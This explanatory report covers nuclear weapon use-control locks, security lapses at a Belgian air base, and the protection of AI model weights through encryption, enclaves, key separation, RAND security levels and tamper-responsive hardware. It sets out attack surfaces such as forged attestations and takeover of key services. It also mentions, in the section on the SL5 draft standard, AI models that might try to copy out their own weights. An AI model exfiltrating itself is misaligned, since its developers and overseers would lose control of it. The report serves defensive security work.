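Companies are arranging HALEU supplies before the rules are in place. The enrichment company Centrus agreed to supply HALEU for up to five of Oklo's reactors in Ohio, with deliveries due to start in 2029 (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment*, 2026). The companies finalized the deal in November 2026, and the reactors will supply a campus for Meta (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment*, 2026). Stricter rules would be cheaper to meet before the fuel arrives, while the companies can still change the design of their storage buildings.

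## Can a stolen nuclear weapon be made unusable?

Engineers can make a stolen nuclear weapon very hard to detonate, but thieves would still have the plutonium or enriched uranium inside it. Features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon are called use control. They extend denial of task into the weapon itself, because thieves who get the weapon past the guards may still be unable to detonate it.

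The best-known form of use control in the United States is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. It grew out of worries about American weapons in Europe.

### From a lone sentry to Kennedy's directive

In late 1960, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos visited a West German airbase with members of Congress and found German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear weapons. According to Burr's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), Agnew asked a young American guard what he would do if the German pilots tried to take off without permission. The guard was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) quotes another version, in which the guard planned to shoot the pilot and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

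Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official, proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. In a July 1961 memo held by the National Security Archive, the State Department's John Pender pointed out that a lock would prevent unauthorized use but would not stop anyone from seizing a weapon. This is essentially the difference between denying the task and denying access. Pender added that the lock would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon.

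The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change. According to archive notes reprinted by OpEd News, their paper gave Pender the impression that units in the field would use the weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

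On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The directive, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims, starting with the technically easiest.

| Aim | Wiesner's view of the available locks |
|---|---|
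| Stop a mentally disturbed individual | Probably decisive |
| Meet legal and political requirements for US control | Outside the scope of the review |
| Stop unauthorized use by US or allied forces in a crisis or war | Would certainly deter it |
| Stop an organized group or foreign power from using a seized weapon | Not fully possible without further development |

The first locks therefore offered only limited protection against theft. Wiesner thought a weapon could meet the last aim only if it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

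Writers disagree about what worried the White House most. Anderson says rogue American officers were at the top of Wiesner's list, even though the government told Congress that the locks were meant to protect the weapons from foreigners. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, believes rogue officers were not the original motive. Wiesner's list is ordered by technical difficulty, so its order does not show which threat worried the White House most. Kennedy issued the directive four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

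Kennedy had chosen the broadest of five options, which Wiesner expected to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the work urgent, but it took much longer than Wiesner expected. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons had no permissive action links and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Bellovin reports that installing the remaining links took another two years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

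### Guessing the code and disabling the weapon

The earliest devices were three-digit combination locks. A four-digit version let two people each hold half of the number, so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. Later codes had six digits, then 12. Some weapons accept several codes, which allows one message to unlock a chosen group of weapons. Some codes are for training and do not unlock anything, and others disable the weapon.

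A long code takes longer to guess, but a limit on wrong attempts can protect even a fairly short one. Suppose each attempt on an invented lock takes ten seconds:

| Digits in the code | Time to try every code | Chance of guessing it in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 28 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | About 116 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 | About 317,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

A thief who tries n different d-digit codes has an n/10^d chance of finding the right one. The four-digit lock delays a thief by only about a day if attempts are unlimited, but a limit of ten would almost certainly leave the thief with a disabled weapon. Later American locks had such a limit, and a weapon that received too many wrong codes had to go back to the factory for reassembly.

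Thieves might also try to get around the lock. Scientists at Livermore began working on this problem in 1961, and by 1964 they had shown that interference with the lock could make a weapon unusable. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Stein and Feaver described the prevailing belief that a thief without the code could not detonate a weapon fitted with one of the newer locks, even with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Anderson adds that competing agencies try to defeat the protection as part of the testing. But the details are classified, so outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust. In 1976, an admiral testified more cautiously to Congress, saying only that the system was meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation.

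Commanded disablement lets a weapon's rightful holders make it unusable before they lose it, much as some computers can erase their own decryption keys. Without this option, a government might detonate the weapon instead. Bellovin quotes an account that the French government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device in Algeria during a revolt by French generals against President de Gaulle, to prevent the military from taking it.

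As with smoke and foam, someone has to give the command in time, but a mistaken command is much more serious because the disabled weapon may need rebuilding.

### The always/never problem

According to Sandia National Laboratories, policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but would never detonate because of an accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. These requirements, known as the always/never problem, can conflict because a lock that makes an unauthorized detonation less likely can also fail when the president wants to use the weapon.

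Suppose each lock on an invented weapon opens for the correct code 99 percent of the time and stops 90 percent of unauthorized attempts. If the locks fail independently and all of them have to open, the results are:

| Locks | Weapon unlocks when authorized | Unauthorized attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | About 98 percent | 1 percent |
| 3 | About 97 percent | 0.1 percent |

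Two extra locks stop almost all remaining unauthorized attempts but triple the failures in authorized use. Someone worried about theft would probably accept that tradeoff, but a commander who expected to fight a war might not.

Safeguards do not always fail independently. In 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Anderson describes five checks that should have caught the error. The handlers worked from an outdated schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown them the warheads, and the navigator checked only the wing without the live missiles. People who know that someone else will check may be less careful.

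Wiesner had expected the worry about reliability, and wrote that the locks were too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable. The harder problem would be getting the code to the people who needed it. If the three locks on the invented weapon open 97 percent of the time but the code arrives in only 80 percent of wartime situations, the weapon will be usable about 78 percent of the time. Even perfect locks would raise that only to 80 percent. Headquarters could release the code to the American custodians in advance, but Wiesner acknowledged that this would return both readiness and control to their existing levels.

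Officials also have to decide how many weapons should share a code. About 7,000 American weapons were in NATO commands at the time of Kennedy's directive. With a single code, one leak could have unlocked all of them. If each batch of 20 weapons had its own code, a leak would have exposed only 20, but headquarters would have had to manage 350 codes and send the right ones to the right units.

The best safeguard depends on where the weapons are. Bellovin explains that the Navy did not use permissive action links at sea because thieves were unlikely to capture a weapon there and messages might not reach a submarine. Instead, much of the crew had to take part in a launch, though the Navy later added a form of use control to its submarines. Britain keeps the arming material in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons, so its officers could fire even if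 an attack had destroyed the government.

The American armed forces resisted the locks for a long time, but eventually saw a military advantage in them. In a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons over more places, making the weapons harder to destroy or capture, without giving up control over their use. The locks therefore helped ensure that weapons would always be available for authorized use, as well as never be used without authorization.

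It is still hard to say how well the United States has balanced the two aims. The Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* says that the military calculates the reliability of its weapons separately from the probability that crews will receive and carry out a valid order. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell how likely an authorized order is to succeed overall. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that for much of the nuclear age the system had leaned "much more strongly toward always."

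### The dispute over eight zeros

Blair's main evidence was the Minuteman force. Kennedy's directive did not cover these missiles, which stood in silos in the United States, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about locks for them. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense at the time, later told Blair that he had personally made sure the missiles got locks. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, replied that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set all the locks to zeros and that every crew knew the combination. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

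When Congress asked, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. That instruction does not prove that the zeros would have stayed there in a war, but Blair pointed out that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. The checklist in a 1978 manual did. According to its official history for 1977, the Strategic Air Command wanted to remove the enable code from the launch centers so that crews would have to receive it with their orders.

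The Air Force may have meant something narrower by "code." But its own records support Blair's main point that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles.

Blair had been urging the Air Force to activate the locks as a defense against terrorists, and co-wrote an article about the danger in 1977. According to the official history, though, the locks were activated so that the Strategic Air Command could save money by having fewer crews. It planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and the new lock made up for relaxing the two-person rule.

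The all-zero code shows that a lock is useless if everyone knows its code. But that code controlled who could launch missiles from a bunker, so it is little evidence of whether a thief could have detonated a stolen warhead.

### Vaults under aircraft shelters

Vaults and use control both protect American nuclear bombs in Europe. At Kleine Brogel Air Base in Belgium, 11 of the 26 aircraft shelters have a vault beneath the floor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kleine Brogel Nukes*. The vault is made of steel and reinforced concrete, and sensors in the concrete detect attempts to break in. Staff raise it with an elevator to reach the bombs. Each vault can hold four bombs, but in 2010 the federation estimated that the base had only 10 to 20.

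The vault increases the dwell time D, and the lock gives a thief more to do after taking the bomb. But the vault only helps while it is closed, and staff sometimes bring bombs up to service or move them. Suppose guards need 10 minutes to respond. If thieves need 30 minutes to open the vault, the guards arrive before they get in. If the bomb is already above ground and the thieves can load it onto a truck in five minutes, they leave five minutes before the guards arrive, and only the bomb's own lock then prevents its use.

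Peace activists got into Kleine Brogel on January 31, 2010. They climbed the outer fence, crossed the runway and passed through a double fence, which already had a hole in it. Kristensen reports in *US Nuclear Weapons Site in Europe Breached* that they walked around for more than an hour before a single armed guard appeared. A Belgian defense spokesperson said they had reached only an empty shelter and had been nowhere near a sensitive area.

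That October the activists released another film and said they had located eight of the 11 shelters with vaults and taken photographs inside one, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2010). The nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis agreed in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Kleine Brogel Bombspotting* (2010) that the pictures appeared to show a vault. The ministry suggested that the footage was old. Lewis answered that it could not have come from the January visit, because there had been snow on the ground then.

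The base was also short of guards. Arms Control Wonk's *Release the Hounds!* (2010) cites a ministry document listing 32 vacancies, with dog handlers especially hard to find. Lewis thought the shelter was probably unlocked because the air force was using it.

The activists tested the fences and how quickly guards noticed and stopped intruders, and the results were poor. If they did stand beside a vault, the base had failed to deny access, because they had reached the target as the earlier timing examples define it. But they did not try to open the vault, so they did not test how long it would hold, whether its sensors worked or how quickly guards would respond to a sensor alarm. They also did not test the locks on the bombs. Kristensen agreed that stealing a bomb from a closed vault would be very difficult, and was more worried about the times when the bombs were above ground.

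Protesters got over two security barriers at Kleine Brogel again in 2018, and police arrested eight of them, according to AFP's *Anti-nuclear protesters breach Belgian air base* (2018). The base is still one of six in Europe that together hold an estimated 125 to 130 American nuclear bombs, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*.

### Why a disabled weapon still has to be found

Whether a lock denies the task depends on what the thieves want to do. It may completely stop thieves who want a nuclear explosion, but a disabled weapon may still be useful to those who want the plutonium or uranium, or plan to spread it as contamination. A lock can therefore justify giving guards more time to prevent a detonation, but it can't justify letting thieves leave with the weapon.

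Thieves with several weapons can also risk ruining some of them. Anderson writes that planners assume a government willing to steal a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of the bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. If thieves have a 2 percent chance of defeating the lock on any one weapon, their chance of defeating at least one lock in five is about 10 percent, and it could be higher if they learn from each failure.

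Use control gives the authorities more time to search, but they cannot know how much. Until they recover the weapon, they cannot be sure the lock has held, so thieves who failed to defeat it could still make a credible threat to use the weapon.

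## How do encryption and separated keys protect model weights?

Encryption scrambles a model's weights so that nobody can run the model without the right key. A thief who copies the encrypted file is much like one who steals a locked nuclear weapon and cannot detonate it. To keep the thief from getting the key too, developers can store it apart from the file and release it only to approved software. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so the weights also need protection while in use.

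### What a thief gains from a copy

A stolen copy of the weights gives a thief the results of the developer's research, data and computing without the expense. The US research organization RAND (2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, but RAND puts the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

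The developer also loses control over how people use a stolen copy of the model, because it cannot block dangerous requests to that copy or close the accounts of people who make them. At least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

### Where the weights have to be readable

Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area, often called an enclave, that the machine's operator cannot read. Model weights can stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes how to run a model this way.

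| Stage | State of the weights | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | A file that is useless without the key |
| Transfer | Encrypted | A file that is useless without the key |
| Loading | Decrypted inside an enclave | Usable weights, but only by getting into the enclave |
| Use | Readable on the AI chip | Usable weights, but only by getting into the chip's protected memory |

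A computer can load encrypted weights onto an AI chip in two ways. In the simpler design, the chip decrypts the weights itself, and the rest of the computer only passes along data it cannot read. In the other, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the AI chip and sends them on. The second design has one more place where a thief could find readable weights.

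The chip needs the unencrypted weights because running a model consists largely of multiplying these numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not ready for AI models of this size.

Without confidential computing, the weights are unencrypted in the computer's main memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Someone who controls the operating system or has physical access to the machine could read them there.

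Even if developers protect the copy that serves customers, a thief could get the same model from an insecure backup or an unencrypted file left over from training. Researchers need copies too, and RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work has full access to the weights. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so developers need to know where every copy is.

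### Keeping the key apart from the file

A long key is practically impossible to guess. The newer weapon locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, but nobody can limit a thief's attempts on a copied file. A computer making a trillion guesses a second would try every 12-digit code in one second. It would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Thieves are therefore more likely to try to steal the key, so developers need key separation, which means storing keys apart from the encrypted data or splitting them among several holders.

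Developers often encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, called the master key. They can then store the encrypted key beside the weights and keep only the master key elsewhere. A key management service holds the master key and uses it on request without revealing it. The service can keep the master key in a hardware security module, a separate device built to protect keys.

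Before releasing the file key, the service needs to know what software is asking for it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the process works like this:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
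3. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted file key to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service decrypts the file key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

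The computer around the enclave carries these messages but cannot read the file key. An attacker who took over that computer could copy the encrypted weights but not use them.

The attacker might have a better chance of getting the weights through the key service. If the service and the weights are in the same cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could change the service's rules and use it to decrypt the weights. Storing the key and the file in different places wouldn't prevent this, because the same login would give access to both.

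A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but then has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the enclave. The developer can also create the key inside the enclave and never let it out, which RAND recommends for the models that would be most dangerous to lose. This is difficult with enclaves that have no permanent storage, because the key may disappear when the enclave shuts down.

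Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a particularly risky model needs loading. If someone finds a flaw in the enclave software, the developer has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version, which would still pass the check.

### Splitting a key among several people

Developers can also require several people to approve access. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and that several, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the full weights. It would also limit the ability to make copies to 20 people.

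Software usually enforces rules like these, so someone who can change the software may be able to get around them. Secret sharing instead enforces the rule mathematically, by splitting a key into several shares and requiring a set number of them to recover it.

For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, here 4, as the slope of the line y = 7 + 4x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

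| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 4 |
| x = 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 8 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The first two holders find that the line rises by 4 at each step, so they go back one step from the first share and get 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders find a rise of 8 over two steps, so they get the same slope and the same secret. The second and third holders go back two steps from the second share and get 4 − 8 = −4, which is again 7.

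One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The second holder knows that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, but for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line does so. If the secret is 0, the slope is 2, and if the secret is 1, the slope is 7. Since the slope was chosen at random, all 11 secrets are still equally likely. By contrast, when early weapon locks gave two people half of a four-digit code each, knowing one half reduced the possible codes from 10,000 to 100.

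Real schemes use much larger numbers. To require three people instead of two, they replace the line with a quadratic curve, which takes three points to determine.

Sharing a key also affects the risk of losing it. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of losing what they hold and a 1 percent chance of having a thief copy it, and that these events are independent:

| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Owner loses the key |
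|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Two shares, both needed | 0.01 percent | About 2 percent |
| Three shares, any two needed | About 0.03 percent | About 0.03 percent |

Splitting a key into two shares and requiring both makes theft much less likely but doubles the risk of locking the owner out. With three shares, any two of which are enough, both risks are small. The advantage shrinks if all three holders keep their shares on the same company network, where one break-in could expose them all.

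Secret sharing protects the key only until the holders combine their shares, because the machine that combines them then has the whole key. That machine should therefore be a hardware security module or an enclave. Secret sharing also works better for a rarely used master key than for a key that a service uses many times a day.

### How much speed does confidential computing cost?

Confidential computing can slow a model by about 1 percent to more than 30 percent, depending mainly on the software. Asad and Grunseid tested a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips with the protection on and off, keeping everything else the same. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two smaller models on a single H100, an older chip.

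| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| B200, running a model with well-configured software | About 1 to 3 percent |
| B200, running a model with standard software | 30 to 40 percent |
| B200, training a model on eight chips | 10 to 13 percent |
| H100, running the smaller model | About 15 percent |
| H100, running the larger model | About 17 percent |

Wang and colleagues give higher figures for the H100, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first piece of an answer.

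With the protection on, the chip does its arithmetic at almost full speed, but communicating with it takes longer. On the B200, each command from the main processor took about 12 microseconds more. In one artificial test, each step was 2.4 times slower when the software sent the commands one by one, but only 4 percent slower when it sent the whole step as a single package. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on NVIDIA's H200, where the slowdown shrank as the chip handled more text at once and spent more of its time calculating.

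A developer running a large service that needs 1,000 chips without the protection would have to buy about 31 more to make up for a 3 percent slowdown, or about 205 more for a 17 percent slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they also published the high ones and explained what caused them.

These speed measurements don't show that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with, turned off.

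### Whom do developers and users still have to trust?

Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the company that runs the computers. Everyone still has to trust the chip makers, because a hardware flaw could expose the enclave's memory, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker forge attestations. RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

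They also have to trust the enclave's software. An attestation shows which program is running, but that program might still leak the weights or the user's questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code. The parties then need to check that the running program came from that code. If the build process always produces an identical program from the same code, each party can build its own copy and compare it with the running one.

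A user who cannot inspect the software has to take the developer's word for what it does with their data. A developer can protect the weights without protecting users' data, and vice versa. For example, a service might keep its weights secret from the cloud company while letting that company read every question users ask.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common way to describe how well a system protects its weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should be able to stop.

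| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. Encryption and an approval rule would not count as two independent layers if the same administrator could switch off both.

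Confidential computing is first included at SL4, with three conditions: the hardware must resist physical attack, the key must never leave the enclave, and the enclave must run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, although it was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips in mid-2024.

They disagreed about much else at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, and others thought that was unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

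### Work on Security Level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. It assumes an attack with the resources of about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

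The standard would keep weights in "weight enclaves," which here means groups of machines in a single building with no outside network connection. The AI chips would store their own keys, decrypt the weights internally and block the rest of the computer from reading their memory. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations. For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

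Current chips do not meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rely on the main processor's enclave to protect their memory and check their code. Existing chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. Because the missing protections take years to develop, the draft recommends that AI developers approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed.

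The draft also treats AI models that might try to copy their own weights out as a kind of insider. It has no measures specifically for this yet, but says many of the defenses against foreign governments should help.

The draft's acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not mean that they or their employers endorse all of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone because they lack the government's powers and intelligence, and because much of the benefit goes to the public. As with guards at nuclear sites, someone has to decide who pays for protection against attacks that may never happen.

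RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five security levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, similar to RAND's earlier levels for weights. Encryption is less useful for protecting this knowledge because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they require more than one person to approve access to weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization and early limits on how fast data can leave. These controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, so they were closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5.

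Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights, and stored passwords and other secrets in key management services. The Decoder reports a separate OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they reach a chip and to let only authorized chips decrypt them. OpenAI has since listed "hardware-backed security" among the protections for its models, but that phrase could cover several different measures.

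There is better public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic require several people's approval than that they keep weights encrypted all the way to the chip. OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs show that both companies have considered this encryption, but not that they use it. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 percent chance that both will launch services built on confidential computing by mid-2027.

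### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All of these measures depend on cryptography that attackers cannot break. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

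The companies did not name the affected algorithms, explain how they found the weaknesses or say exactly when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the encryption of any company's weights. That depends partly on which of two kinds of cryptography the weaknesses are in.

Bulk encryption, most widely done with AES, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and is fast enough for files as large as a model's weights. Public-key methods use a pair of keys and are better suited to small jobs, such as sending a file key to an enclave or signing an attestation.

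| Method | Job | If an attacker can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk encryption | Encrypts the weights | The attacker can read a stolen file without the key |
| Public-key exchange | Carries the file key to the enclave | An attacker who recorded the exchange can recover the file key |
| Public-key signatures | Show which software is asking for the key | An attacker can forge an attestation and ask for the key |

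The companies' advice suggests that the problem is in public-key methods, because the post-quantum standards replace those, but neither company has confirmed this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published earlier, in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a newer public-key signature method. It also describes an attack on a version of the symmetric cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

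Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They plan to move their most critical systems sooner. Three days before announcing this plan, they and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the US government's call for a faster switch (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026)).

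Switching cryptographic methods does more to prevent future thefts than to undo past ones. Once a key service rejects the old signatures, forging them no longer works. But a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights and recorded the key exchange can keep both until someone can break the old method, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later." Re-encrypting the weights with a new key would not change the thief's copy, though the model might be out of date by the time the thief could read it.

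Signatures may take longer to replace than the other methods. Some AI chips carry a permanent identity key from the factory and use it to sign attestations. If a chip cannot sign with a newer method, the developer may have to replace the chip.

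## How does hardware that erases its keys under attack work?

The hardware surrounds its keys with sensors and erases the keys as soon as the sensors detect someone breaking in, so a thief who takes the device doesn't get the keys. Banks have long used small modules of this kind to protect customers' PINs. An AI server is harder to protect this way because it is much larger, gives off far more heat and needs regular repairs.

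### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper-evident hardware shows afterward that someone has interfered with it, as a seal on a nuclear container does. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to get into, for instance because the manufacturer has set its circuits in epoxy. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts during an attack, usually by erasing its secrets, which engineers call zeroization.

Evidence of tampering is sometimes enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. They think seals and cameras could help, because nobody could easily tamper with a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed. A developer protecting model weights needs more than evidence, because one breached server could expose the whole model and discovering the theft later would not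 bring the copy back.

Destroying keys before an enemy gets them is a much older practice than computing. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when sailors threw them overboard. But surprise attacks often left no time for this, according to Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*. Engineers therefore built cipher machines that erased their key settings when someone opened the case.

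### From detection to erasure

In a modern device, a fine conductive mesh surrounds the circuits, and a monitor continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device has no outside power.

Once the monitor detects an attack, it erases the keys without waiting for a person to decide. The device can then no longer decrypt files or sign messages, and any service that depends on it stops until staff install new keys or switch to another device.

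The device has to erase its keys before the attacker can read them. Suppose a thief's tool needs two seconds to get from the mesh to the memory of a hypothetical device. An erasure that takes five milliseconds finishes almost two seconds before the tool reaches the memory, while one that takes three seconds finishes a second after.

An AI chip also has to clear the weights themselves, because it holds them unencrypted while it runs the model. Petrie and Aarne recommend deleting all confidential data along with the keys. They also suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any chip that stops sending it and avoid putting a compromised one back into service.

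### IBM's coprocessors and FIPS 140-3

The US standard for this kind of hardware is FIPS 140-3, which NIST, the federal standards agency, published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels. ISO/IEC (2012), the international standard behind it, is meant to cover settings from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The testing company atsec (2019) summarizes the physical requirements:

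| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover and evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and a response when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, with protection against extreme conditions and deliberately induced faults |

AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a Level 3 module should respond to tampering by immediately erasing any unprotected secrets. But the module may respond only to tampering at its covers and doors, and an attacker can go through a wall instead, as with a vault. Anderson describes a "huge gap" between the top two levels in earlier versions of the standard, and writes that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack.

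IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a server, was the first product to reach Level 4 under the original standard, according to Tech Monitor. Its mesh had four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductor inside a plastic sheet. IBM sealed the sheet in a chemically similar material, which made the conductors hard to find.

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to defeat its hardware. However, he and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could get the card's banking software to reveal PINs or keys. The sensors could not detect this because nobody had touched the enclosure. An AI chip in a perfect enclosure would have the same weakness if its software gave out the weights on request.

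IBM has kept developing the design. IBM (2023) states that its 4770 card meets Level 4 in every applicable area of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST's *Certificate #4558* for the card had an end date of September 21, 2026, and NIST has moved the older 4769's certificate to its historical list. A buyer who needs a current certificate has to check which version of the standard it covers, though an expired certificate does not mean that anyone has broken the card.

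In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that had reached the top level, all from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear how well they would withstand attackers with a government's resources.

### Enclosures that need no battery

Batteries shorten a device's life, and battery-powered meshes can be sensitive to their surroundings, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids the need for constant power. It is a fingerprint that an object gets from tiny differences in manufacturing. When the device starts up, it measures the mesh in its enclosure and calculates a key from the results. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements change and the device cannot recover the key.

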